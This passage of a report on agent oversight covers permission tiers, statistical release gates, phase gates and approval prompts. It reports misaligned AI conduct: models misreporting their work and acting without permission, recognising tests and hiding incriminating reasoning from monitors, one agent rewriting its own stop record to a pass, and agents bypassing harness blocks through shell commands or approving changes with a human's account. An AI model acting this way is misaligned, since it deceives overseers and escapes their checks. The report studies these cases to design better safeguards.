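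The table is easier for a manager to read than 33 technical classes, and it covers actions that are not commands, such as sending a message. But its domains can be too broad: "Finance" includes both a $2 refund and a $20,000 transfer. The resolver classifies commands by severity but doesn't take the agent's job into account. When several rules apply, both designs enforce the strictest one, so adding a rule never loosens existing restrictions, but more rules produce more false alarms.

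ElephantBroker enforces its decisions by intercepting tool calls. For example, a rule against deploying during a code freeze blocks the deploy even if a supervisor approves it. Lemkin's Replit agent had no such limit. Lupascu and Lupascu have checked that ElephantBroker behaves as designed, but they have not measured whether it prevents agents in real use from causing harm.

### Sorting the shop agent's six abilities

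ElephantBroker's four levels suit the shop, with one change: the level can depend on the amount and on which system the action affects.

| Ability | Level | Reason | Limit behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | Free | It changes nothing. | The folder holds no passwords, and the network is closed by default. |
| Run tests | Free | The shop can discard and rebuild the sandbox. | The tests use invented data and stop after ten minutes. |
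| Edit code | Logged | Version control can restore any earlier state. | The agent works on its own branch and cannot edit its permissions or the deployment settings. |
| Deploy to the live site | Approval needed | The shop can roll back, but customers may meet the fault first. | Each permit covers one deploy of one approved version. |
| Issue refunds | Approval needed up to $50, forbidden above | Money is hard to recover once paid. | The payment provider enforces the $50 and $500 caps. |
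| Change the live database | Forbidden | One command can destroy every record. | The agent's account can only read. |

Running tests means running code that the agent has just written, so the agent can do it without approval only because of the sandbox. Requiring approval for every edit would constantly interrupt the engineer for little gain, since an edit can't affect customers until somebody approves the deploy.

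Refunds are the most debatable entry. ElephantBroker's coding role would forbid them, but resolving the double charges includes repaying customers, and the caps keep the possible loss small. The daily cap also catches a long series of small refunds that would each look acceptable if checked individually.

The ban on database changes slows work the most. If the payment fix needs one, the agent can write it and try it on a copy, but an engineer has to run it on the live system. The ban is also incomplete, because the live site must be able to write to the database, and so any code the agent deploys can write to it too. No permission on the agent's account prevents that. Whoever approves a deploy therefore needs to see every change to code that touches the database, and the shop needs a backup that neither the agent nor the site can delete.

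## Evaluation gates before an agent is released

Hard limits cap the damage a bad agent can do, but the shop still needs to know whether its agent works well. An engineer who rewrites the prompt could make the agent worse at finding payment faults, or quicker to propose refunds, without breaking any limits. An evaluation gate tests each new version of the agent and blocks its release if it fails. Software companies have long done this with ordinary programs, running automatic tests after every change to the code. Agents are harder to test because the same version can pass a test on one run and fail it on another.

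### From a change to a verdict

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a gate for agents and an open-source program that runs it. Bhardwaj treats an agent as the combination of a prompt, a set of tools, a model and the code that orders its steps, so changing any of these produces a new version. In one of his examples, an agent sends 93% of support tickets to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the provider updated the model without notice. A gate that runs only when the agent's developers change something would miss this drop, so it should also run on a schedule.

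Suppose the engineer adds a line to the prompt. This triggers a test run, in which the harness starts the new version in a sandbox and gives it a set of scenarios. Each scenario has an input, such as the complaint about double charges and the faulty code, and a description of an acceptable result. The harness records every tool call with its output and cost. An evaluator then marks each run as acceptable or not. The evaluator can be a fixed rule (no test customer pays twice), a second model acting as judge, or a written contract that the agent must satisfy. The shop can also have the evaluator check the sequence of calls and reject a run in which the agent fixed the fault but skipped the tests. Finally, a rule turns the marks into a verdict. A pass releases the version, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person.

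A test result covers only what the test scenarios exercised. If an agent has ten tools and the tests use only three, a perfect score is no evidence about the other seven. Bhardwaj's gate therefore combines tool coverage with four similar measures and sends a version to a person when the total is too low. To check the tests themselves, the program deliberately damages the agent, for instance by deleting an instruction from its prompt, and counts how often the test results change.

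### Repeated runs and the Wilson interval

An agent's runs vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. One success may be luck and one failure a fluke, so the gate has to run each scenario many times and allow for chance. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of true pass rates that fit an observed one:

interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

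Here p is the share of runs that passed, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A version passes if the lower end of the interval is at or above the bar, and fails if the upper end is below it. In every other case the result is inconclusive. With a bar of 0.85, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets these verdicts:

| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
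| 50 | 45 | 0.79 to 0.96 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 0.83 to 0.94 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 0.851 to 0.934 | Pass |

The last row only just clears the bar. With 179 successes, the lower end would be 0.845 and the verdict inconclusive.

The rule is stricter than a simple cutoff at 0.85. In 50 runs, a version passes with at least 48 successes and fails with 37 or fewer, while anything from 38 to 47 is inconclusive. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has about an 11% chance of passing in 50 runs and a slightly better than even chance in 200. A team that wants a clear result must either do many runs or build an agent whose success rate is well above 0.85.

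The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same throughout. Bhardwaj points out that providers may store and reuse answers to identical inputs, in which case 50 runs provide less evidence than 50 independent runs would. A provider may also update the model during the test.

### The cost of repeated runs

Telling a 90% agent from an 80% agent takes about 100 runs per scenario, if the shop fixes the number in advance. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for each release. Comparing a new version with an old one takes even more runs, because both pass rates are uncertain:

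n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² · [ p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new) ] / (p_old − p_new)²

The two z values depend on how often the shop will tolerate a false alarm (α) and a missed decline (β). If α is 5% and β is 10%, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs of each version, though the shop can reuse the old version's results.

A sequential test can reduce the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each run, the program updates a score that measures how much better the results fit an 80% agent than a 90% one. A success lowers the score by 0.12 and a failure raises it by 0.69. With the same error rates, the version passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. A version therefore passes if its first 20 runs all succeed, and fails if its first five all fail. Bhardwaj's formulas imply an average of about 54 runs, whether the true rate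 is 90% or 80%.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100, or 78% fewer. But the agents in that comparison passed every run, which is the fastest way to pass the test, and an agent closer to the pass threshold would need more runs. The tasks were also small, and all 7,605 runs in the study cost $227, or about three cents each.

*AgentAssay*'s best-known figure deserves more doubt. Besides marking runs as acceptable or not, the program condenses each run into 14 numbers, such as how often the agent called each tool, how many steps it took and what it cost, and tests whether these numbers have shifted between versions. Bhardwaj reports that this "fingerprint" had 86% detection power, compared with 0% for pass rates. But the experiment introduced no faults and pass rates stayed at 100%, so they had no change to detect. The fingerprint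 may have picked up harmless variation, which would count as a false alarm at a release gate. The idea is still useful for the shop, because an agent that starts reading twice as many customer records per task could still pass every scenario.

Bhardwaj also reports a 100% saving from reusing recorded runs. As Bhardwaj concedes, this can't apply to a new version's release test, because that version has no recorded runs yet.

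### Average scores and forbidden actions

Suppose the shop's agent fixes the fault in 190 of 200 runs and deletes the customer table in one of the other ten. Its pass rate is 95%, with an interval from 91% to 97%, so it easily meets the threshold. The pass rate counts the deletion the same as a fix that didn't work.

*AgentAssay* partly avoids this because a version fails if it fails any scenario. But it tolerates a share of bad runs within each scenario. For actions such as deleting customer data, the shop needs a separate rule that fails the version if the agent makes a single forbidden call in any run. The sandbox must include a dummy database and a dummy refund tool so that the agent can attempt these calls. The live harness would block them, but that block would be the only thing preventing the damage.

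Extra runs narrow the interval, which makes a version that is truly above the bar more likely to pass. Under the forbidden-action rule, however, extra runs can only lower the chance of passing. An agent that makes a forbidden call once in 1,000 runs has an 18% chance of failing in 200 runs and a 63% chance in 1,000. A team that wants to release its agent therefore has a reason to test less, so someone outside the team should set the number of runs beforehand. Even then, 200 clean runs cannot rule out a failure this rare.

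More scenarios also make it harder for a good version to pass. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of 50 independent scenarios, it has only an 8% chance of passing them all. Otherwise, the result would usually be inconclusive and go to a person, who may soon start approving such results without much thought.

### Gates on whole models

The shop can test its own prompt and tools, but it rents the model from a developer, whose gates determine which models the shop can use. Developers run capability tests to measure what a model could do if somebody misused it or it acted on its own. A high score means the model needs stronger safeguards. They also run alignment tests to measure whether the model behaves as people want, and a low score is a reason not to release it.

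OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties release to capability tests. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, put GPT-6 Astra at this level, the first of the company's models to reach it. OpenAI still released the model, but the result led it to require stronger safeguards. Other developers have used similar thresholds. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues note that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, in the versions they examined, treated a model's ability to complete certain multi-step tasks on its own as a sign of higher risk.

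A gate before public release would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test inside OpenAI. OpenAI now has earlier gates as well, and describes an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra that could block the model even from internal use. It also tested the model against attacks that had worked on it in earlier rounds, and simulated its behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different controls for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases, which are structured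 arguments backed by evidence, an aspiration for now.

A company that sets its own gate can also change the requirements. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Changes can also make a gate stricter. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered its original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The law limits the company's freedom to some extent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, including where it goes beyond the law.

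### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

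Both faults matter for bounded autonomy because an agent that doesn't ask for permission bypasses any checkpoint that relies on it to ask, and one that misreports its actions makes the record people use to judge it unreliable. A model with these faults might still score well on average, because going ahead without permission often gets the task done.

The decision is good evidence that an alignment gate can stop a commercially valuable model. It is weaker evidence that the gate stops every model it should, since there is no announcement when a model wrongly passes. If the gate allows each model to be slightly worse than its predecessor, small declines can add up over several versions, so the gate also needs a fixed minimum standard.

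### Tests that leak or reject correct work

A gate is only as reliable as its test, and even widely used tests can become unreliable. Developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, to compare coding agents. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to the research institute Epoch AI (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

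Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but nobody should expect the two errors to cancel out. More runs don't help with either, because they reduce only the effect of chance. If an agent's work is correct with probability p, the gate observes

observed pass rate = p · a + (1 − p) · b

where a is the share of correct work that the evaluator accepts and b is the share of wrong work that it accepts. Suppose the shop's agent is right 95% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of wrong work. The observed rate is 86.5%, and a good agent would probably get an inconclusive verdict even after 200 runs. Bhardwaj recommends fixed rules over model judges where possible, and averaging several judgments where not.

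The shop can write test scenarios from its own past faults, keep them private and replace them regularly, which is an advantage over using a public benchmark. An engineer can also read a sample of the rejected runs to see whether the agent or the test was wrong. This takes time, and a small company may not have enough past faults to build a good test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real work. If it recognises a share e of the tests, then

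observed misbehaviour = e · m_test + (1 − e) · m_real

where m_test is how often it misbehaves when it recognises a test and m_real is how often it misbehaves when it doesn't. A model that misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests will misbehave in only 0.2% of them. In 200 runs, the gate would most likely see nothing at all.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated and could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, therefore did not regard the model's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that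 read its reasoning, according to the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

One remedy is to make tests so similar to real work that the model can't tell them apart, which is a good reason to simulate real internal tasks, as OpenAI did. Another is to count only runs in which the model showed no sign of recognising the test, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Neither remedy removes the problem, and OpenAI cautions in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

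The problem affects passes much more than failures. If a model misbehaves even though it may have recognised the test, its misbehaviour is a real warning, so the result that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative than a pass would have been. A gate is therefore better at rejecting bad versions than at certifying good ones, and the shop should keep its hard limits on an agent that has passed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

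Outside reviewers can check whether a developer's tests support its conclusions. In October 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report claiming that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

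If a conclusion depends on a model's limited capabilities, a developer would need new evidence to release a more capable model on the same grounds, even if every alignment test gave the same result. The review also shows the value of access to unpublished material. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

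### Assisted evaluation and autonomy certificates

Most of these tests measure how well an agent performs or behaves. Feng and colleagues outline a test for autonomy, called an assisted evaluation, that measures how much help an agent needs to pass. The help increases by one level of their scale each round. A standby user first only approves or rejects actions, as at level 4, then also offers advice and preferences, as at level 3, and so on down. The user, who may be a person or another AI agent, logs each intervention, and the evaluator assigns a level based on the log of the round in which the agent passes. Reaching level 1 takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects.

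They see such tests as a step toward the autonomy certificates they propose. Each certificate caps an agent's autonomy level for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer, which could be a government agency, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, runs its own private tests and either grants the certificate or asks for changes. Other developers and agents can read the certificate before they work with the agent.

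A new tool voids the certificate, because the issuer tested the agent without that tool. Suppose the shop's agent earned a level 4 certificate when it could only read and edit code. If it then gets a tool that changes the database, it will face decisions the test didn't cover, and nobody knows whether it will ask for approval before making them. Moving the agent to a new environment also voids the certificate. In either case the developer must apply again, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates.

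The proposal has practical difficulties. A shop that changes its prompt every week would need an issuer that can recertify its agent very quickly. The certificate could also lapse without the shop's knowledge if the provider updates the model, as in Bhardwaj's ticket example. An assisted evaluation measures only how much help an agent needs, so it can't guarantee that the agent will always involve the user as much as its level requires. The issuer would also have to test what the agent does when the user refuses approval or doesn't answer. A harness that blocks the action until somebody approves it would be stronger evidence than any number of runs in which the agent asked for approval on its own.

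## Phase gates within a task

An agent that passes its evaluation gate can still go wrong on a particular task. If in the first minute it misreads the engineer's message about double charges, it may spend the next two hours building on that mistake. Phase gates are meant to catch such mistakes partway through. The agent works freely within each phase, and a person or a program checks the result before the next phase begins.

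### Five phases of the payment fix

| Phase | What the agent hands over | Who or what checks it | What counts as passing | Where the work goes on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The suspected cause, the evidence for it and the files to change | The engineer | The cause explains the complaints, and the changes go no further than the fix | Back to planning, with comments |
| Design | The intended change and its requirements, such as "a retried payment never charges twice" | The engineer, after a second model has looked for common defects | A test can decide each requirement | Back to design, or to the plan if the cause now looks wrong |
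| Build | The new code | A program | The code compiles, and only the listed files have changed | Back to the build |
| Test | Test results for that exact version | Tests that the builder did not write | New and old tests all pass | Back to the build, or to design if a requirement was wrong |
| Deploy | The tested version and a way to undo the release | The engineer | It is the version that passed, and the undo works | Back to testing, with the old version still live |

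Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, describe a similar arrangement, which they used for nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, including software, books and the paper itself. At each stage, a reviewer model that can read but not edit checks the document against a list of defects for that stage, and the user then approves the document before the next stage starts. During the build, a fresh copy of the model receives one task and a list of the files it may change. Across four of the projects, the reviewer's first reports identified defects serious enough to block work in 15 of 20 documents. Typical examples were success criteria that depended on taste and tests that nobody could run as written. Nobody checked how many of the reported defects were real.

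The early gates need a person more than the later ones do, because no software test can show that a plan addresses the right problem. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a review of research on agents in software development, finds that industry uses agents most in testing, deployment and maintenance, where running the software shows whether the output is right.

*Megrez* (2026), an agent for formal mathematics, shows this division clearly. A person first confirms that a formal statement means the same as the one in the textbook. The agent then searches for a proof on its own, and software accepts the proof only if it proves the unaltered statement, relies on no unapproved assumptions and leaves the whole project compiling. The person checks the translation because the software would reject a wrong proof but accept a correct proof of a mistranslated statement.

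A gate also needs evidence that the agent did the work, because agents often mark work as complete without checking it. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 of one developer's sessions with a coding agent. The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, 186 of them (58%) without running any check after the edit. In *LoopSkill* (2026), a separate program decides whether work may advance, and it doesn't accept an agent's message as proof. *Loop Engineering* (2026) also ties the evidence to one exact version of the code. Otherwise, the agent could pass the tests, edit the code again and deploy the untested version.

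### How errors add up over twelve steps

Suppose the payment fix takes twelve steps, and each has a 3% chance of an error that spoils the result. Without any checks, the chance of a flawed result is

1 − 0.97¹² = 31%

Now put a gate after every four steps. The chance that a four-step phase contains an error is f = 1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5%. The gate catches a share c of flawed phases, and the agent redoes each of those from scratch until it passes. Then

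chance that a phase passes with a flaw: q = f(1 − c) / (1 − fc)

chance of a flawed result = 1 − (1 − q)³

total work compared with no gates = 1 / (1 − fc)

| Gate | Flawed results | Extra work for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | None |
| Catches 15% of flawed phases | 27% | 2% |
| Catches 80% of flawed phases | 7% | 10% |

The benefit depends almost entirely on how many errors each gate catches. Three gates that miss most errors improve the shop's results very little, though they make the process look much more careful. The table does not include reviewers' time.

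These figures assume that the gate never rejects sound work, that each redo is a fresh attempt and that errors are independent. Relaxing the first assumption mostly adds work. If the better gate also rejects 10% of sound phases, the extra work rises from 10% to 22%, and about 8% of results are flawed.

The second assumption matters more, because an agent that has misunderstood the request may make the same mistake every time. If it always does, it will resubmit flawed work until the gate misses the flaw, which takes five attempts on average, and the share of flawed results returns to 31%. Each rejection should therefore include an explanation of what was wrong, and after two or three rejections the work should go to a person.

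Errors aren't independent either. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 software features, each built in two to ten stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results. Agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. Even the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%.

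Agents got the next stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed, compared with 22.6% after one that failed. Differences in feature difficulty could explain part of this gap, but it was almost as large when the researchers compared different agents on the same stage. In 94.9% of stages after a failure, agents never noticed the earlier error. Catching an error early could therefore save several later phases, a benefit that the formula leaves out. However, the study didn't test gates, so it doesn't show how much they would have helped.

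It does show that the last gate should check the whole product. Of the 273 runs that passed the final stage's tests, 69 failed the test of the complete feature.

### Rejected plans and rejected permission requests

The strongest usage evidence on plan approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic gives no sample size and doesn't say what counts as rejecting a plan.

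Users may have good reasons to scrutinize a plan more than a permission request. A plan arrives before the agent has changed anything, so the user can correct it in one sentence. It describes the work in terms of what the user wants, which the user knows best, while a permission request may show a long command whose effects are hard to judge. Plans are also rarer. Most individual permission requests are harmless, so users may be right to approve nearly all of them.

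But part of the gap could arise because a plan bundles many decisions, and an objection to any one of them is enough to reject it. If a plan covers 16 actions and users object to each one independently 3% of the time, they will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39% of plans without paying any more attention to each action.

A rejection rate also can't tell us how many errors users catch, because

rejection rate = f · c + (1 − f) · a

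where f is now the share of plans with a flaw, c the share of flawed plans that users reject and a the share of sound plans that they reject. Suppose one plan in ten is flawed. Users who catch every flawed plan and turn down 32% of the sound ones will reject 39% overall. So will users who miss every flawed plan and turn down 43% of the sound ones, perhaps because they changed their minds or disliked the layout. To measure c, researchers have to plant known errors, as Anthropic did with single commands, where paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

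Rejection rates also vary between systems. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) report in *Waypoint* that HULA, a coding system in which engineers must approve a plan before the agent writes code, had an approval rate of 82%. They also ran their own experiment on plan review.

### An experiment on plan review

Felder and colleagues built an interface that breaks a plan into assumptions, decisions and checkable criteria, and lets the developer comment on each one. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they had never seen. They used the new interface for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without further help.

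| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Times developers sent a plan back | 21 | 21 |
| Separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |

Developers sent back 54% of plan versions in the ordinary mode and 57% in Waypoint, but they asked for very different things. This is direct evidence that the rejection rate is a poor measure of review quality. In the ordinary mode, more than a fifth of the comments and requests were about how the plan looked.

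The extra ten minutes did not clearly lead to better software. All 32 implementations passed the tests for the requested features, and so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. The tasks may have been too easy for a plan to matter. The tests also covered so little that one implementation passed even though the agent had stopped after the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

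Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan by itself, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. Felder and colleagues also cite earlier research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. A better-looking plan could therefore make people more confident without making them better at finding errors. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the plans.

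### A good plan badly executed

Approving a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents using four different models tried to fix software faults. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, patch it and test the patch. Agents often skipped the reproduction step, changed the order or added steps. All four models fixed fewer faults without the plan, but a plan with a missing step could produce worse results than no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved results for all four. The models were weaker than today's best, so current agents may follow plans more closely.

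An agent can be right to depart from its plan. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction step on easy faults. In some other cases, agents succeeded only without the plan, because following it had led them to write a test that reproduced the fault incorrectly and then work on it repeatedly without progress. A gate should therefore check whether the agent delivered the results the plan specified, and leave it some freedom in how it gets there.

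In the Waypoint experiment, Felder and colleagues checked whether agents fulfilled the requests that developers had added to the plans. Agents fulfilled 31 of 33 in Waypoint and 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. Six of the seven failures in the ordinary mode were planned tests, final checks or step-by-step deliveries that never happened. Waypoint also requires the agent to record evidence for each criterion it marks complete, which may explain more of the difference than the review itself. The comparison is rough because the requests in the two groups were not the same.

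A stronger approach is to turn the approved plan into a hard limit. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs laboratory experiments. A person approves each campaign once, including the samples the agent may use, the objective, the method and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. Software then checks every submission against the approved plan, so the agent doesn't need to ask again. The shop could enforce its list of files in the same way, but it could not enforce "fix the cause of the double charges" like this, so it still needs the test gate.

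### Tests written by the agent they check

The test gate is the easiest to automate, and the agent will write the tests if asked. But an agent that misunderstood a requirement will probably test for the wrong thing. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 engineering programs that agents had checked themselves but that failed an independent test. In 71 of them, the program and the calculations used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption.

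The results from Wang and colleagues suggest that such a gate would be weak. Agents' code failed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 1,304 stages, but the agent's own last test had failed in only about 200 of those. A gate that sends work back whenever the agent's last test fails would therefore catch about 15% of flawed stages. It would also reject roughly one sound stage in eight. In the twelve-step example, this gate would leave 30% of results flawed and add 15% to the work, while the gate that catches 80% would add less work and leave far fewer results flawed.

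Agents also tend to explain away the failures they do see. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed self-test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an older fault. It had confirmed this on the original code in only 23 of those 321.

Real use can expose what such tests miss. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a program for building software that passed all its agent-written tests but, when the researchers tried it on real projects, could at first build little beyond a simple C program. Fixing it took about another week. The shop could likewise replay a day of old orders through the new payment code and count the charges.

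Another remedy is to have a separate model instance write the tests. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had an agent build three small services and write tests for them, then measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected. The builder's own tests caught 85.1%. Tests by a second copy of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation, caught 95.4%. Most of its success came from tests it wrote from the specification before seeing the code. A model from another company did no better than the builder. A fresh context therefore mattered more here than a different model, though the study compared only one pair of models.

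The builder's code handled the tricky cases correctly, but its tests did not cover them. All of its programs were correct, so every block was a false alarm. Used as a release gate, the second model's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Many of these blocks came from a bug in the researchers' own test software, but the gate still blocked 8 of the 15 after that bug was fixed. A person would have to decide whether the test or the code was wrong in those cases, or the builder might change code that was already correct.

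### Gates that become formalities

A gate can stay in place after people stop using it to check the work. Six of the ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their time on them or approved them without review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change later or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the code line by line, which is reasonable. Another barely read the code because they had already seen the plan. A team that rushes through the plan like the first person and barely reads the code like the second checks neither carefully.

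Agents can also weaken a gate. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, the main agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory after each group of tasks, and had to stop if it found an undeclared change. It flagged 11 of 247 checks but stopped for only four of those 11. Most of the changes were harmless, such as temporary files from a cloud backup. But in one case, the agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the log still showed the stop, but the agent continued.

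The same agent once asked the researchers whether it should replace some figures in a book, and it treated their vague answer as consent. The reviewer model warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the agent started them within two minutes without asking again. The researchers later ordered it to reverse the change. These cases show that a gate, like a hard limit, should run outside the agent's control. They don't show how often such things happen, because there are only a few of them, all from the researchers' own projects, with no comparison group.

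The software that enforces a gate must also verify who gave the approval. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. An agent using the technical lead's account gave the only approval for 71 of the 263 changes merged under this rule. The shop's plan and deploy gates should therefore require a login that the agent cannot use.

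## Human approval of single actions

A login that the agent cannot use proves who approved an action, but not whether that person reviewed it. Plan and deploy gates require a person's judgment a few times per task. Most coding agents can also request approval between these gates, before running a command or changing a file that the rules don't already allow. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined in April 2026. They say the prompts provide a strong security guarantee because every sensitive action needs a person's explicit consent. They also warn that users turn into "OK-button machines", in which case the guarantee is worth little. Researchers have since measured how often people refuse requests they should refuse.

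### From tool call to answer

Suppose the shop's agent finds that a customer paid twice for order 2047, and the model produces a call to refund $38. The harness checks the call against its rules, finds that refunds need approval, and holds it while the model waits. The engineer sees a prompt showing the tool, the order number and the amount.

If the engineer allows the call, the harness sends it to the payment provider and passes the receipt back to the model. If the engineer denies it, the harness returns a refusal, preferably with a reason, and the model tries another way to continue. The engineer may also be able to edit the call. If they lower the refund to $19, the harness has to report the change to the model, or the model will continue as if the customer had received $38.

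Approval is useful only if the harness runs the same call that the engineer saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the approval prompt show the recorded tool, file and recipient instead of the agent's own description of them. It also recommends a new check if any of these change after the review.

A denial can be ambiguous. An engineer who refuses a command that deletes a folder may object to that command, or to deleting the folder at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting users say which they mean, because the agent may otherwise try the same thing another way. Of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 77 involved bypassing the harness's rules through the command line. In some of these, the harness blocked its own reading tool from opening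 a file, and the agent printed the file's contents with a shell command.

### Once, for the session or always

Users can often extend an approval to similar calls for the rest of the session or permanently. This saves time, but the permission can be far wider than the action that prompted it. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. Codex asked to run a line of script containing the editing command "sed -i", and offered an option to allow it and not ask again for "sed -i". A user who picks that option to finish a one-word edit also approves every later edit that uses the command, which can rewrite any file the agent has access to.

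These permissions tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found no principled way to narrow them in any of the systems they examined. The shop could at least make permanent approvals expire after a month, so that the engineer has to decide whether the agent still needs them.

Another option is to decide in advance which actions need a prompt. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such a policy for a scientific computing platform. Agents may read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before they submit any computing job or write anywhere else in the user's home folder, since the agent's own permission settings may be there. The policy depends on where the agent acts and what it does, so a user hurrying through a prompt cannot widen the agent's permissions by accident.

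### Commands with hidden effects

Most prompts show a command and leave the user to work out what it will do, which contributed to the problem in 31 of Zhong and colleagues' reports. Some of these commands were long and hard to read, but short ones can be just as opaque. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, so even an expert can't judge it from the prompt alone. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user approves an ordinary build command in a project that relies on a malicious package. The package's script reads the user's login key and changes their settings, but the prompt shows only the build command.

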